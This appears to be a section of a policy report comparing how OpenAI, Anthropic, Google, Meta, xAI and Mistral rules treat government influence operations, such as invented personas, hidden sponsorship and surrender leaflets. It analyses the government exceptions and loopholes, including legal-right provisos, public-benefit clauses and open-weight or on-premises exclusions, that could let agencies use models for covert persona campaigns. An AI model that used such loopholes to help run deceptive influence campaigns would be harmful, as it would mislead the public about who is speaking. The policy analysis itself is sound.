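OpenAI assesses government requests under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company wrote them with help from David Kris, a national security expert, published them on 8 July 2026 and also applies them to its existing Pentagon work. The principles rule out the same things that the usage policy treats as fixed limits. They do not categorically exclude intelligence operations or "offensive and defensive military operations", and they do not mention influence or psychological operations.

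OpenAI's limit on evasion comes closest to prohibiting these operations. OpenAI will not support the use of AI to break the laws that govern public authority, or to circumvent elections, approval requirements or audits. A military unit would violate this limit if it ran personas without the defense secretary's authorisation or hid the campaign from Congress. A properly approved campaign abroad would not, because it conceals its source from a foreign audience and not from the officials who supervise it.

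OpenAI holds that governments should make the hard choices about the use of force and intrusions on privacy, provided they answer to their publics and act within the rule of law. It could easily extend this reasoning to foreign influence operations. But OpenAI could also justify a refusal, because it wants its partnerships to strengthen democratic governance and says its duty is to all of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with planting fake citizens in another democracy's debates. These aims are general, though, and a reviewer could weigh them against the military benefit.

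OpenAI expects its decisions to build up "case law" that will make the principles clearer. It commits to sharing these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but not to publishing them, so outsiders may never learn how it ruled on an agency's request for a persona campaign.

### The Model Spec on political persuasion

Alongside its usage policy, OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledges that the ones it sells do not yet fully match it. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules rank highest, and cannot be overridden by users, developers or even OpenAI's own system messages.

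One root rule forbids the model to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, including by producing content specifically designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups. OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests include advice on turning Indian voters against their government, and social media posts that use economic worries to stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain. The model may write persuasive content for a broad audience, such as a speech in favour of a candidate.

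In another example, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him neutral information and general arguments for the other side without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

This rule depends on targeting, not concealment, which produces some odd results. A government could post general arguments for a port agreement under the names of forty invented residents without breaching the rule, but it would breach it by publishing a signed appeal that played on the fears of one ethnic minority. The rule also conflicts with military practice. Psychological operations units study a target audience so that they can tailor messages to it, and when the subject is politics, the model may have to refuse to help with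 that tailoring.

Near the start of the Model Spec, OpenAI makes a broader commitment. It says it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and it promises to uphold this principle "across all deployments of our models". Taken literally, this covers a classified network as well as ChatGPT, and it is OpenAI's strongest written restriction on persona campaigns. However, the passage does not define manipulation, and OpenAI did not repeat the promise in the national security principles it published eight months later.

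It is also unclear what happens to the root rule when OpenAI grants a government an exception. No message can switch the rule off, so OpenAI would presumably have to train a different version of the model or apply a different specification. Its national security principles list "model behavior specifications" among the safeguards for government partnerships, so the company has at least considered setting them for this work.

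OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published that December, announced new principles for users under 18. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI does not announce every update, so it may have changed the political rule without saying so.

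### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's procedure for checking before release whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe. The first version tracked persuasion as a risk. The highest risk level, "critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

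OpenAI does not track persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because persuasion does not meet the new criteria. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

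The Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine is a useful test of this reasoning. Propaganda against vaccination during a pandemic could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths, although nobody has shown how many people that campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale or cost. It could argue that the campaign's harm was not new, because the military managed it with human operators, but the harm from a system that ran tens of thousands of convincing personas for the price of a few hundred might meet the definition.

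A better argument for OpenAI is that persuasion is hard to measure. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) cites an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside the company who thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. He considered persuasion difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a biological or cyber attack.

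Several critics disagreed. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools to counter manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems come close to posing it.

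In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide part of the answer but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that persuasion was not even a "research category", the lower tier OpenAI had just created. This is the strongest objection, because OpenAI intended that tier partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. If persuasion is hard to measure, it should have been moved to that tier rather than dropped from the framework.

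OpenAI's decision to replace its pre-release persuasion test matters more for government customers than for the public. The test measured how persuasive a model was regardless of who bought it, but the measures that replaced it depend on the customer. OpenAI can grant an agency an exception to its usage policy, and its investigators have much less information about how a model is used on a classified network than on ChatGPT.

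OpenAI brought influence operations back into its risk documents in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, including a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of the framework's four categories of systemic risk, "harmful manipulation", expressly includes influence operations and election interference. For the other three, OpenAI sets tiers of capability that help it decide whether a model is safe to release. It sets none for manipulation, so there is no stated level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

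### The five tasks under OpenAI's rules

| Task | Ordinary customer | Agency with OpenAI's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse foreign propaganda | Yes, within the privacy rules | Yes, within the privacy rules |
| 2. Draft a signed broadcast abroad | Probably | Probably |
| 3. Write true surrender messages | No, if the purpose is military | Probably |
| 4. Run invented personas abroad | No | Only with an exception to the ban on deceit |
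| 5. Secretly sway the government's own voters | No | No, unless OpenAI departs from its own principles |

For task 1, the customer's purpose matters more than the request. An intelligence agency needs approval to analyse a year of foreign broadcasts, but a university does not. Identifying the likely authors could also break the rule against profiling individuals. The model is unlikely to refuse, since OpenAI wants it to translate, summarise and classify material that the user supplies, even when it is sensitive.

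A foreign ministry that explains its trade policy in a signed broadcast (task 2) may not need approval, but an army unit that drafts the same text probably does. Neither use is campaigning or lobbying in the usual sense, unless the broadcast urges listeners to vote a certain way or pressure their legislators. The root rule in the Model Spec becomes relevant if the ministry or army unit tailors the text to one section of the foreign public.

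Surrender messages (task 3) are not deceptive if their promises are genuine, and OpenAI's principles do not rule out offensive military operations. But a message that also describes what will happen to those who keep fighting might fall under the policy's ban on threats and intimidation, so even this request could need an exception.

In task 4, "impersonation" applies most clearly to personas that use a real person's identity, but "deceit" also covers invented ones. OpenAI's national security principles would not prevent it from granting an exception for a lawful campaign, but its promise in the Model Spec about scaled manipulation would. If the personas took sides in a foreign election, the clause on election interference would apply too. Its wording does not depend on who is interfering, so it applies equally to American and Russian agencies unless OpenAI grants an exception.

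Task 5 violates OpenAI's ban on deceit and, near a vote, its ban on election interference. An exception for the Pentagon would also contradict OpenAI's refusal to help governments break the laws that restrain them, because section 398(c) forbids such work. The rules are harder to apply to an allied democracy that has no comparable statute and wants to promote an unpopular policy at home between elections. Its government might break no law, and OpenAI would have to decide whether hiding the source from voters counts as evading accountability. A reviewer could decide that it does, because voters can hardly hold a government to account for messages they do not know it sent. But OpenAI's own examples of evasion are mostly about audits, approvals and lines of responsibility inside the state, so a reviewer could also decide that it does not.

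## Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

While OpenAI cut its public rules on deception to a few general words, Anthropic made its own longer and more specific. Its usage policy now has a section on deceptive campaigns that covers task 4 almost item by item. But since at least June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to write different rules for governments, and it has published very little about how it uses that right.

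### The rules on deception, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contained one short ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". Social media companies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Anthropic made no exception for governments at that stage.

By June 2024 Anthropic had replaced this line with a list of rules against misinformation. Customers could not create misleading information about a person, group or institution, promote conspiratorial narratives against one, or provide false medical information. They also could not "create fake personas to falsely attribute content or mislead others about its origin", but this rule applied only if they acted "without consent or legal right".

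Under that proviso, the Pentagon could argue that it was allowed to invent a resident of Manila. A fictional person cannot consent, but the Pentagon could cite section 1631 and an approved operation plan as its legal right to create him. OpenAI's similar wording at the time covered only the impersonation of a person or organisation, so Anthropic's loophole was arguably wider. It was still too narrow for a whole campaign, because the same policy also barred customers from generating fake comments or convincing people that they were talking to a human when they were not, and neither rule had an exception for legal right.

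The 2024 version was much stricter about open persuasion. Anthropic forbade customers to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", or to run campaigns to sway the public on specific policies. Read literally, these rules prohibited many versions of task 2, the signed broadcast to a foreign public, even if every word was true.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended the blanket ban, which users had found too broad for policy research and civic education. Anthropic now banned political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. These included "artificial or deceptive political movements", which misrepresent the source, scale or nature of a campaign. A foreign ministry could now use Anthropic's models to argue its case openly, but still could not use them to fake a citizens' movement in its support. The rule on personas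 kept its exception for users with consent or a legal right.

The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic had posted it by 21 October, the date of the copy recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic deleted the proviso in this version, and the persona rule now exempts only parody, satire and fiction that the customer clearly discloses as such.

The new section on deceptive campaigns goes further than the earlier rules. Anthropic forbids customers to use fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is behind them, how many people hold a view, or whether they are dealing with a human. Customers also may not hide the sponsor of "messaging intended to influence public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", or spread material through supposedly independent outlets to conceal its common source. These rules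 apply even if the message is true. A campaign that fails the test on visible sources, one of three that Yadav and colleagues propose, now violates Anthropic's policy on that ground alone.

Anthropic also forbids customers to build or sell tools for such campaigns. If the software SOCOM wants is meant to run fake accounts, a contractor that used Claude to write it could therefore break the policy without posting a message. SOCOM's plan to rehearse campaigns on simulated people is less clear-cut. Simulated people aren't real people being misled, so the rehearsal would break the policy only if it helped prepare a deceptive campaign.

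The Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine would break the rules on fake personas, hidden sponsorship and false health information. It would probably also break a lesser-known rule against using Claude to get around other platforms' terms, because most social networks prohibit fake accounts.

The new version is looser in one respect. The 2025 text banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting" based on individual data, but the current section on democratic processes has no such rule. An honest, signed message tailored to a single voter now seems acceptable if it follows the privacy rules. OpenAI's Model Spec has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it restricts tailoring.

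### Older terms in federal orders

A federal agency may have agreed to a different usage policy from the public one. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* lists the company's "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude suits national security work. But Anthropic attached the June 2024 version of its policy to its 2025 terms for buyers through Carahsoft. Since a revision generally does not apply until the next order, an agency could still be working under the 2024 text after a newer one took effect for the public. If the agency considers a revision a material change, the two sides must negotiate over it.

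Such an agency could argue that it had a legal right to create personas, although the current public policy no longer allows that argument. The old ban on promoting a political position would also apply to it, so a broadcast under its own name might be a violation when an ordinary customer's was not. Anthropic surely did not intend this combination, which results from attaching an old policy to a long-term order.

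It is unclear how many agencies still hold such orders. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, ended a separate contract that had made Claude available to all three branches of government. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies that March, describes both events.

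### The exception clause

The exception for governments is a single sentence near the top of the usage policy. Its wording is identical in the June 2024 and November 2026 versions.

Only "certain governmental customers" can receive an exception. Anthropic does not restrict this group to the United States, democracies or intelligence agencies, and it does not describe how a government would apply. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards through dedicated programmes, but Anthropic lists none for influence work. It is also unclear whether contractors qualify. Anthropic has worked through national security contractors since 2024, but a company that runs a campaign for a military unit is not obviously a governmental customer.

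Anthropic makes the exception through a contract that may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". These criteria would rule out persona campaigns by a tax office or a health ministry. But they do little to restrain a psychological operations unit, because its mission is to influence foreigners and Congress has affirmed the Pentagon's authority to do so in secret.

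The more demanding condition is that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards must be "adequate to mitigate the potential harms addressed by this Usage Policy". Anthropic alone judges whether they are. A contract for intelligence analysis could reduce the harm by, for instance, requiring that the agency collected its data lawfully. But a persona campaign works only if people are wrong about who is speaking, which is one of the harms the policy addresses, so a safeguard that prevented this harm would also end the campaign. Anthropic could still decide that the remaining harm was small enough if the campaign had a narrow audience, such as a terrorist group's recruiters. That would be much harder to argue for a campaign aimed at the general public of a friendly country.

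OpenAI's newer procedure is similar, but it lists some restrictions that OpenAI will not lift for anyone. Anthropic's clause has no such list, and it does not commit Anthropic to publishing the exceptions or letting outsiders review them.

### What Anthropic allowed in June 2024

Anthropic's June 2024 announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, gives the clearest account of an actual exception. The company was offering Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies, and had written "a set of contractual exceptions" for agencies it had carefully selected.

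The exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and providing early warning of military activity so that diplomats might have time to prevent it. Analysis needed an exception because the general policy prohibited tracking people's communications without their consent, and much foreign intelligence consists of such tracking.

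Anthropic kept all its other restrictions and specifically mentioned those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An agency could therefore use Claude to find another state's fake accounts but not to write false stories for fake accounts of its own.

Anthropic limited these exceptions "at present" to models at AI Safety Level 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines these levels and requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not mention this limit when it described its government addendum in the 2026 complaint, so the exceptions probably now cover models above that level.

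### The support page and its critics

Anthropic also has a help article called "Exceptions to our Usage Policy". In early 2026, during the company's conflict with the Pentagon, the article gave the example that Anthropic "may allow foreign intelligence analysis" for "carefully selected government entities" if the analysis complied with applicable law. It said "all other use restrictions" in the usage policy remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Of these, only domestic surveillance was not in the 2024 announcement.

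In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Safeguards*, the index to this part of the help centre, still listed the article under the same title. The index gives only titles, so it does not show whether Anthropic has reworded the passage. Even if it hasn't, the passage's effect has changed, because "all other use restrictions" now includes the rules on deceptive campaigns that Anthropic added in November.

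Critics argued online that Anthropic promises much less in the passage than it appears to. Because the passage opens with "for example", they read both sentences as describing one arrangement, in which a selected agency may analyse intelligence and the ban on disinformation happens to stay. On this reading, another agency's contract might not include the ban. The critics said that if Anthropic had wanted to exclude this, it could have promised to publish every exception. They also pointed to its two red lines in the Pentagon dispute, on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that act without human control. They took the choice of these two as a sign that Anthropic would give up its other restrictions.

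Defenders read the second sentence as a general rule that all other restrictions remain. Disinformation campaigns are on the list of restrictions, so on this reading the ban still applies whatever exception an agency obtains. Defenders accepted that Anthropic would compromise on some things for the US national interest, but saw no reason to think that disinformation was one of them. A restriction can be in force without being a red line, which is something a company will never concede.

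The critics have the better grammatical argument. "All other" must refer back to something, and the only candidate is the intelligence analysis in the first sentence, which Anthropic offers as an example. Suppose a landlord writes, "For example, we may allow a tenant to keep a cat. All other rules, including the one against dogs, remain." Most readers would conclude that dogs are forbidden, but the landlord would not have lied if a neighbour with a different lease had a dog.

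The 2024 announcement is better evidence for the defenders. In it, Anthropic described exceptions it had already written and said without qualification that the other restrictions remained. If the announcement was accurate, none of those exceptions had lifted the ban on disinformation campaigns as of June 2024. But later contracts could have lifted it, which the clause in the usage policy plainly permits.

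Under Anthropic's reseller terms, the phrases "for example" and "including" are "not limiting". If the same rule applied to the support page, Anthropic could grant exceptions for things other than intelligence analysis, as the critics say. The page's list of surviving bans would also be incomplete, which helps the defenders, because a ban on fake personas could remain even though the page does not mention them.

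However, the rule does not govern the help article, which probably does not govern anyone's contract. The reseller terms list the usage policy as part of the agreement, but not the help article. An agency with its own addendum would look for its rights in that addendum.

### The addendum in the court complaint

Anthropic confirmed in its March 2026 complaint that it has a "government-specific addendum to the Usage Policy", and said that it does not impose the same restrictions on the military as on civilian customers. The one example it gave of what the addendum permits was analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the general policy would not allow civilian users to do.

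Anthropic gave the same example in 2024, and both times introduced it with the words "for example". The defenders can take the repetition as a sign that intelligence analysis is still the main or only exception. The critics can reply that Anthropic passed up another chance to describe the addendum's limits.

Other passages suggest that intelligence analysis is probably not the only exception. Anthropic also listed "military operations" among the requests that civilian rules would prohibit but that Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, is less likely to refuse. It said that it had worked with the Pentagon to change its usage restrictions but had always kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It made no similar statement about disinformation. That omission is weak evidence of an exception for disinformation, because the lawsuit was about the two restrictions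 and Anthropic had no reason to discuss a third. Anthropic also had an interest in showing the court how accommodating it had been, so it may have overstated its concessions.

The complaint also shows that a ban kept for government customers can be narrow. In it, Anthropic listed software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defence applications, although its support page still bans malicious cyber operations. Both statements can be true if a lawful attack on an enemy's network does not count as malicious. A psychological operations unit could similarly argue that a lawful campaign with accurate messages is not a disinformation campaign, even if the messages appear to come from someone else.

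In the same complaint, Anthropic said it had substantially agreed to the Pentagon's later request for "all lawful uses", apart from its two red lines. This supports the critics' view of what Anthropic was willing to concede, but an offer made during negotiations does not show what the existing addendum allowed.

Neither side can prove its case while the addendum is secret. The critics are right that Anthropic has never publicly promised to keep the ban on disinformation in every contract. But nobody has produced a contract without the ban, and Anthropic kept it in the one set of exceptions it has described in any detail.

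### Accurate messages from invented people

Even if every government contract bans disinformation campaigns, the ban may not cover invented people who say only accurate things. The forty invented residents who support the American port agreement, for example, might make only true claims about jobs and shipping.

Anthropic's texts are inconsistent on whether using fake personas counts as disinformation. The 2023 policy banned coordinated inauthentic behaviour "or" disinformation campaigns, which suggests Anthropic saw them as separate, and the support page keeps by name only the ban on disinformation campaigns. The June 2024 policy did not use the word "disinformation", so the restriction kept in that month's announcement had no exact counterpart in the policy. The current policy puts the persona rule under the heading "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation". Anthropic could now argue that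 a fake persona is disinformation whatever it says, but an agency whose addendum dates from 2024 or 2025 could answer that the word had a narrower meaning when it signed.

How much this matters depends on whether the addendum amends the general usage policy or replaces it. If it only lifts the restriction on intelligence analysis, the invented residents remain forbidden, because the policy bans fake personas separately. They may be allowed if the addendum replaces the policy with a shorter list of prohibitions in which "disinformation campaigns" is the only item about persuasion. The public descriptions fit an amendment better, since Anthropic calls the document an addendum and has said that all other restrictions remain.

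### The five tasks under Anthropic's rules

The table applies the current general policy, then the exception as Anthropic has publicly described it. It leaves out anything else an unpublished addendum may allow.

| Task | General policy | With the published exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse foreign propaganda | Themes and audiences, yes; tracking individuals, no | Yes, if the agency has legal authority |
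| 2. Draft a signed broadcast abroad | Yes, if it is accurate | Yes, if it is accurate |
| 3. Write true surrender messages | Probably, if signed; unclear if not | No change |
| 4. Run invented personas abroad | No | No |
| 5. Secretly sway the government's own voters | No | No |

The exception was made for Task 1. A university can already ask Claude to identify the themes in a year of foreign broadcasts, since Anthropic permits aggregated analysis and journalism. Finding the likely authors is riskier, because the policy restricts monitoring a person's online activities or communications without consent, even through data that someone else collected. The exception lets a selected intelligence agency do this, but it doesn't lift the restriction on censorship, so the agency still may not ask Claude to pick out posts for the government to censor. An agency that found a foreign network and wanted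 a platform to remove it would have to consider whether its request amounted to censorship.

Task 2 has been fairly simple since September 2025, because the government argues its case under its own name and Anthropic no longer objects to political advocacy as such. False claims about another country or its leaders would still violate Anthropic's rules.

For task 3, a signed and truthful promise of good treatment deceives nobody, and Anthropic states that its policy does not categorically exclude any line of business. However, the policy prohibits "intimidation" and names "battlefield management" as a forbidden form of tracking people. A general leaflet about how to surrender does not fall under either prohibition, but a message telling a particular soldier that his position is known and that he will die there might count as both intimidation and tracking.

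It is also unclear whether Anthropic's ban on hidden sponsorship covers an unsigned message urging soldiers to surrender. The ban applies to messages meant to influence public opinion, officials or "other decision-makers". That last phrase seems to refer to people with some official power, though a conscript considering surrender also has a decision to make. The published exception does not resolve this, because it covers only analysis. The addendum may well do so, given that Anthropic speaks of supporting military operations.

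Task 4 violates the general policy in several ways, and an exception for intelligence analysis does not cover it. A military unit would need a separate exception for fake personas and hidden sponsorship, and Anthropic would have to judge that the contract mitigated the harm. The clause allows Anthropic to grant such an exception, and the public might not find out.

Anthropic's clause is an obstacle to task 5 because it ties any exception to the customer's "legal authorities". The Pentagon has no authority to influence American voters in secret, since section 398(c) forbids it. A government whose own law did not address this would have a better argument, as it would with OpenAI. Anthropic would then have to decide whether any safeguard could make up for misleading voters about who was trying to persuade them. The safeguard requirement is the only condition in the clause that does not depend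 on the customer's own law.

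## The policies of Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

The usage policies of Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral cover deception more briefly than Anthropic's and don't mention influence operations. They also lack a clause written for governments, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have. A military customer may still have more freedom with some of the four companies' models, because Meta has opened its Llama models to selected governments through public announcements, and Mistral does not apply its usage policy to software that customers run on their own computers.

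### Google's exception for public benefit

Google, which makes the Gemini models, last changed its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* on 17 December 2024. The policy bans "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities". Its examples include frauds, scams "or other deceptive actions", misleading claims about democratic processes, and impersonation of "an individual (living or dead)". Customers also may not claim a human alone created something the model wrote. Most of these rules apply only to someone who acts "in order to deceive".

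None of Google's examples clearly covers invented personas. The impersonation rule probably doesn't apply to a fictional resident of Manila, because he is not an individual, living or dead. But his posts are meant to look like a person's own words, which comes close to a false claim of human authorship, and running forty such personas is plainly a "deceptive action". Google therefore very likely forbids task 4, though its policy takes more interpretation than Anthropic's. A signed and accurate broadcast (task 2) breaks none of these rules. True surrender messages (task 3) probably don't either, because the policy has no general ban on military use.

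Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The second ground does not mention governments, but they are the customers most likely to argue that their deceptions serve the public. Google does not specify which public it means, so an officer who used fake Filipino accounts to discredit a Chinese vaccine could have claimed a benefit to Americans, even though the harm fell on people in Manila. Unlike Anthropic's clause, Google's exception does not require a contract, legal authority or adequate safeguards, and it could in principle cover any of the five tasks.

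Google's policy applies only to products and services "that refer to this policy", so an agency that buys Gemini through a negotiated contract would have to check whether its contract includes the policy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes such a contract from July 2025, but many of the released documents are heavily redacted.

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the December 2024 rewrite as simpler language with no new policies and no change in enforcement. Google made a more important change on 4 February 2025, when it rewrote its AI Principles, which govern what the company itself will build and sell. The rewrite removed the list of four kinds of application that Google had said it would not pursue. According to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck,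 2025), these were weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights.

Google's list never included influence operations, so the rewrite did not lift a ban on them. Two of the deleted items could still have restrained some campaigns. Propaganda against a vaccine during a pandemic is arguably "likely to cause overall harm", and the promise on surveillance might have limited how closely an agency could track people who wrote foreign posts. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that a spokesperson, when asked about the deletion, pointed to a company blog post with the line "democracies should lead in AI development". That is a reason to sell to democratic governments, but it doesn't address what they may do with the product.

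### Meta's ban on military use and the governments it exempts

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run a copy. Each generation of Llama has a policy with rules on its use.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", spam, and "false online engagement, including fake reviews". It also bars users from presenting the model's output as human work. These rules cover task 4 more directly than Google's do, because forty invented residents arguing under news articles are clearly fake engagement. Meta allows impersonation of "another individual" if the user has consent, authorization or a legal right. An army might try to rely on that exception, as it might have under Anthropic's older policy, but it applies only to the impersonation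 rule.

Meta also bans use related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Read literally, this stops an army from using Llama for surrender messages, and it may stop an intelligence agency from analysing foreign propaganda. The ban is listed under activities that risk death or bodily harm, so a military lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a truthful leaflet. US agencies have not needed that argument since November 2024, when Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to agencies working on defence and national security, and to private companies supporting them.

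The 14 partners Clegg named included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help national security teams with tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg's other examples were mostly logistics, aircraft maintenance, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing. He did not mention psychological operations, and he left it to countries to use AI ethically and in accordance with international law.

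Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* called the move an exception to the acceptable use policy. But when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after Clegg's announcement, the policy still banned military use and exempted no government. The US Army therefore has to rely on a blog post, or on a separate agreement that Meta has not published.

It is also unclear which rules Meta lifted. It must have lifted the military ban for these customers, since the announcement would otherwise have had no effect, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it also lifted the rules on deception. The most natural reading is that a psychological operations unit may now use Llama to write truthful surrender messages, but that inventing personas still violates the rules, even for the Pentagon.

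Meta then extended the offer abroad, first to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. It did not name Israel. For the EU countries, the offer conflicts with another part of the Llama 4 policy, which withholds rights to Meta's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the EU. A French ministry is neither an individual nor a company, but a contractor in Paris working for it might have no licence to use the models.

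Meta's newest models are called Muse, and the menu beside its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer. Meta offers Muse through its Model API, which lets customers send requests to models on Meta's computers. According to a comparison of the terms by ConductAtlas, Meta has divided the models on that service into standard and discounted tiers and has a separate policy on geographic use. The Llama 4 policy covers the use of Llama 4, and Clegg's announcement concerned Llama, so neither the ban on fake engagement nor the permission for armed forces to use Llama automatically applies to Muse. If Meta hosts the model, it can see and stop misuse in ways that it cannot with a downloaded copy.

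### xAI's rules on false identities

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, now uses the name SpaceXSI in its policy. Its rules on deception have become more detailed since 2025. The *xAI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) contained one broad instruction, "Don't mislead people as to the nature and source of Outputs". In the *SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August 2026, the company kept the heading "don't mislead" but deleted that sentence. It now forbids customers to fabricate "identities, credentials, signatures, endorsements", to impersonate a real person deceptively, or to mislead others about their use of AI by "creating fake accounts".

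The new wording covers invented people more clearly than the old wording did, but it is weaker on hidden sponsors. A persona campaign needs fabricated identities and fake accounts. A government can send an unsigned message without using either. That message might have broken the old rule about the source of outputs, depending on whether "source" meant the AI model or the person behind the message.

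The way xAI groups its rules could matter to a government lawyer. It lists fake accounts under "Not complying with laws or regulations", so a military unit with a properly approved operation could argue that its accounts are lawful and therefore allowed. But the rule on fabricated identities comes under "Causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", where legal authority is not an obvious defence. The ban on espionage is in the same group. It could restrict an intelligence agency that wanted to process intercepted messages, but probably not one that only read public broadcasts.

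xAI's policy also requires customers to be transparent about their use of AI. Applied strictly, this would require a foreign ministry to disclose that Grok had helped draft a broadcast issued in the ministry's own name, and an army to do the same on a surrender leaflet. xAI probably did not intend this, since most of its examples involve fraud or passing off someone else's service.

xAI includes no exemption for governments. Its nearest equivalent lets customers circumvent safeguards if they belong to an official testing team or have "official written consent", where the 2025 version had asked for the company's "official blessing". With that consent, xAI could let an agency use a version of Grok that refuses less. On the wording of the policy, though, the ban on false identities would still apply.

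xAI's *Terms of Service* for enterprises, in the version of June 2025, bind business customers to the acceptable use policy as xAI updates it. The company launched a separate product, Grok for Government, in July 2025, the month in which it also signed a Pentagon contract. A government contract can replace these standard terms.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

The 28 November 2025 version of Mistral's *Usage Policy* forbids content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others". The phrase "intended to deceive others" covers posts by invented residents even if everything in them is true, because the posts are meant to deceive readers about who is speaking. This version also prohibits content related to "military and warfare", the phrase that OpenAI had deleted from its own policy almost two years earlier.

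A few weeks later, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded Mistral a framework agreement that lets all of the ministry's forces and services, and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use the company's models (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The ministry gave notice of the award on 16 December 2025, and the agreement runs for three years (Army Recognition, *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*).

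Mistral's usage policy is compatible with the agreement because it covers only products on Mistral's own platform. It excludes the company's open-source models and products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Mistral said that the French armed forces would run its software on "France's own infrastructure", and that it would adapt models using defence data. The policy therefore does not cover those systems, and Mistral did not need to write an exemption for governments.

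As far as the public record shows, the exclusion is still in place. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes it from the July 2026 text. The dated changes in June and September were small. In June, Mistral changed its chatbot's name from Le Chat to "Vibe" and introduced a form for reporting violations, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). In September, it reorganised the page without changing the scope, ConductAtlas found. The rule against deceptive content, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, was also unchanged that month.

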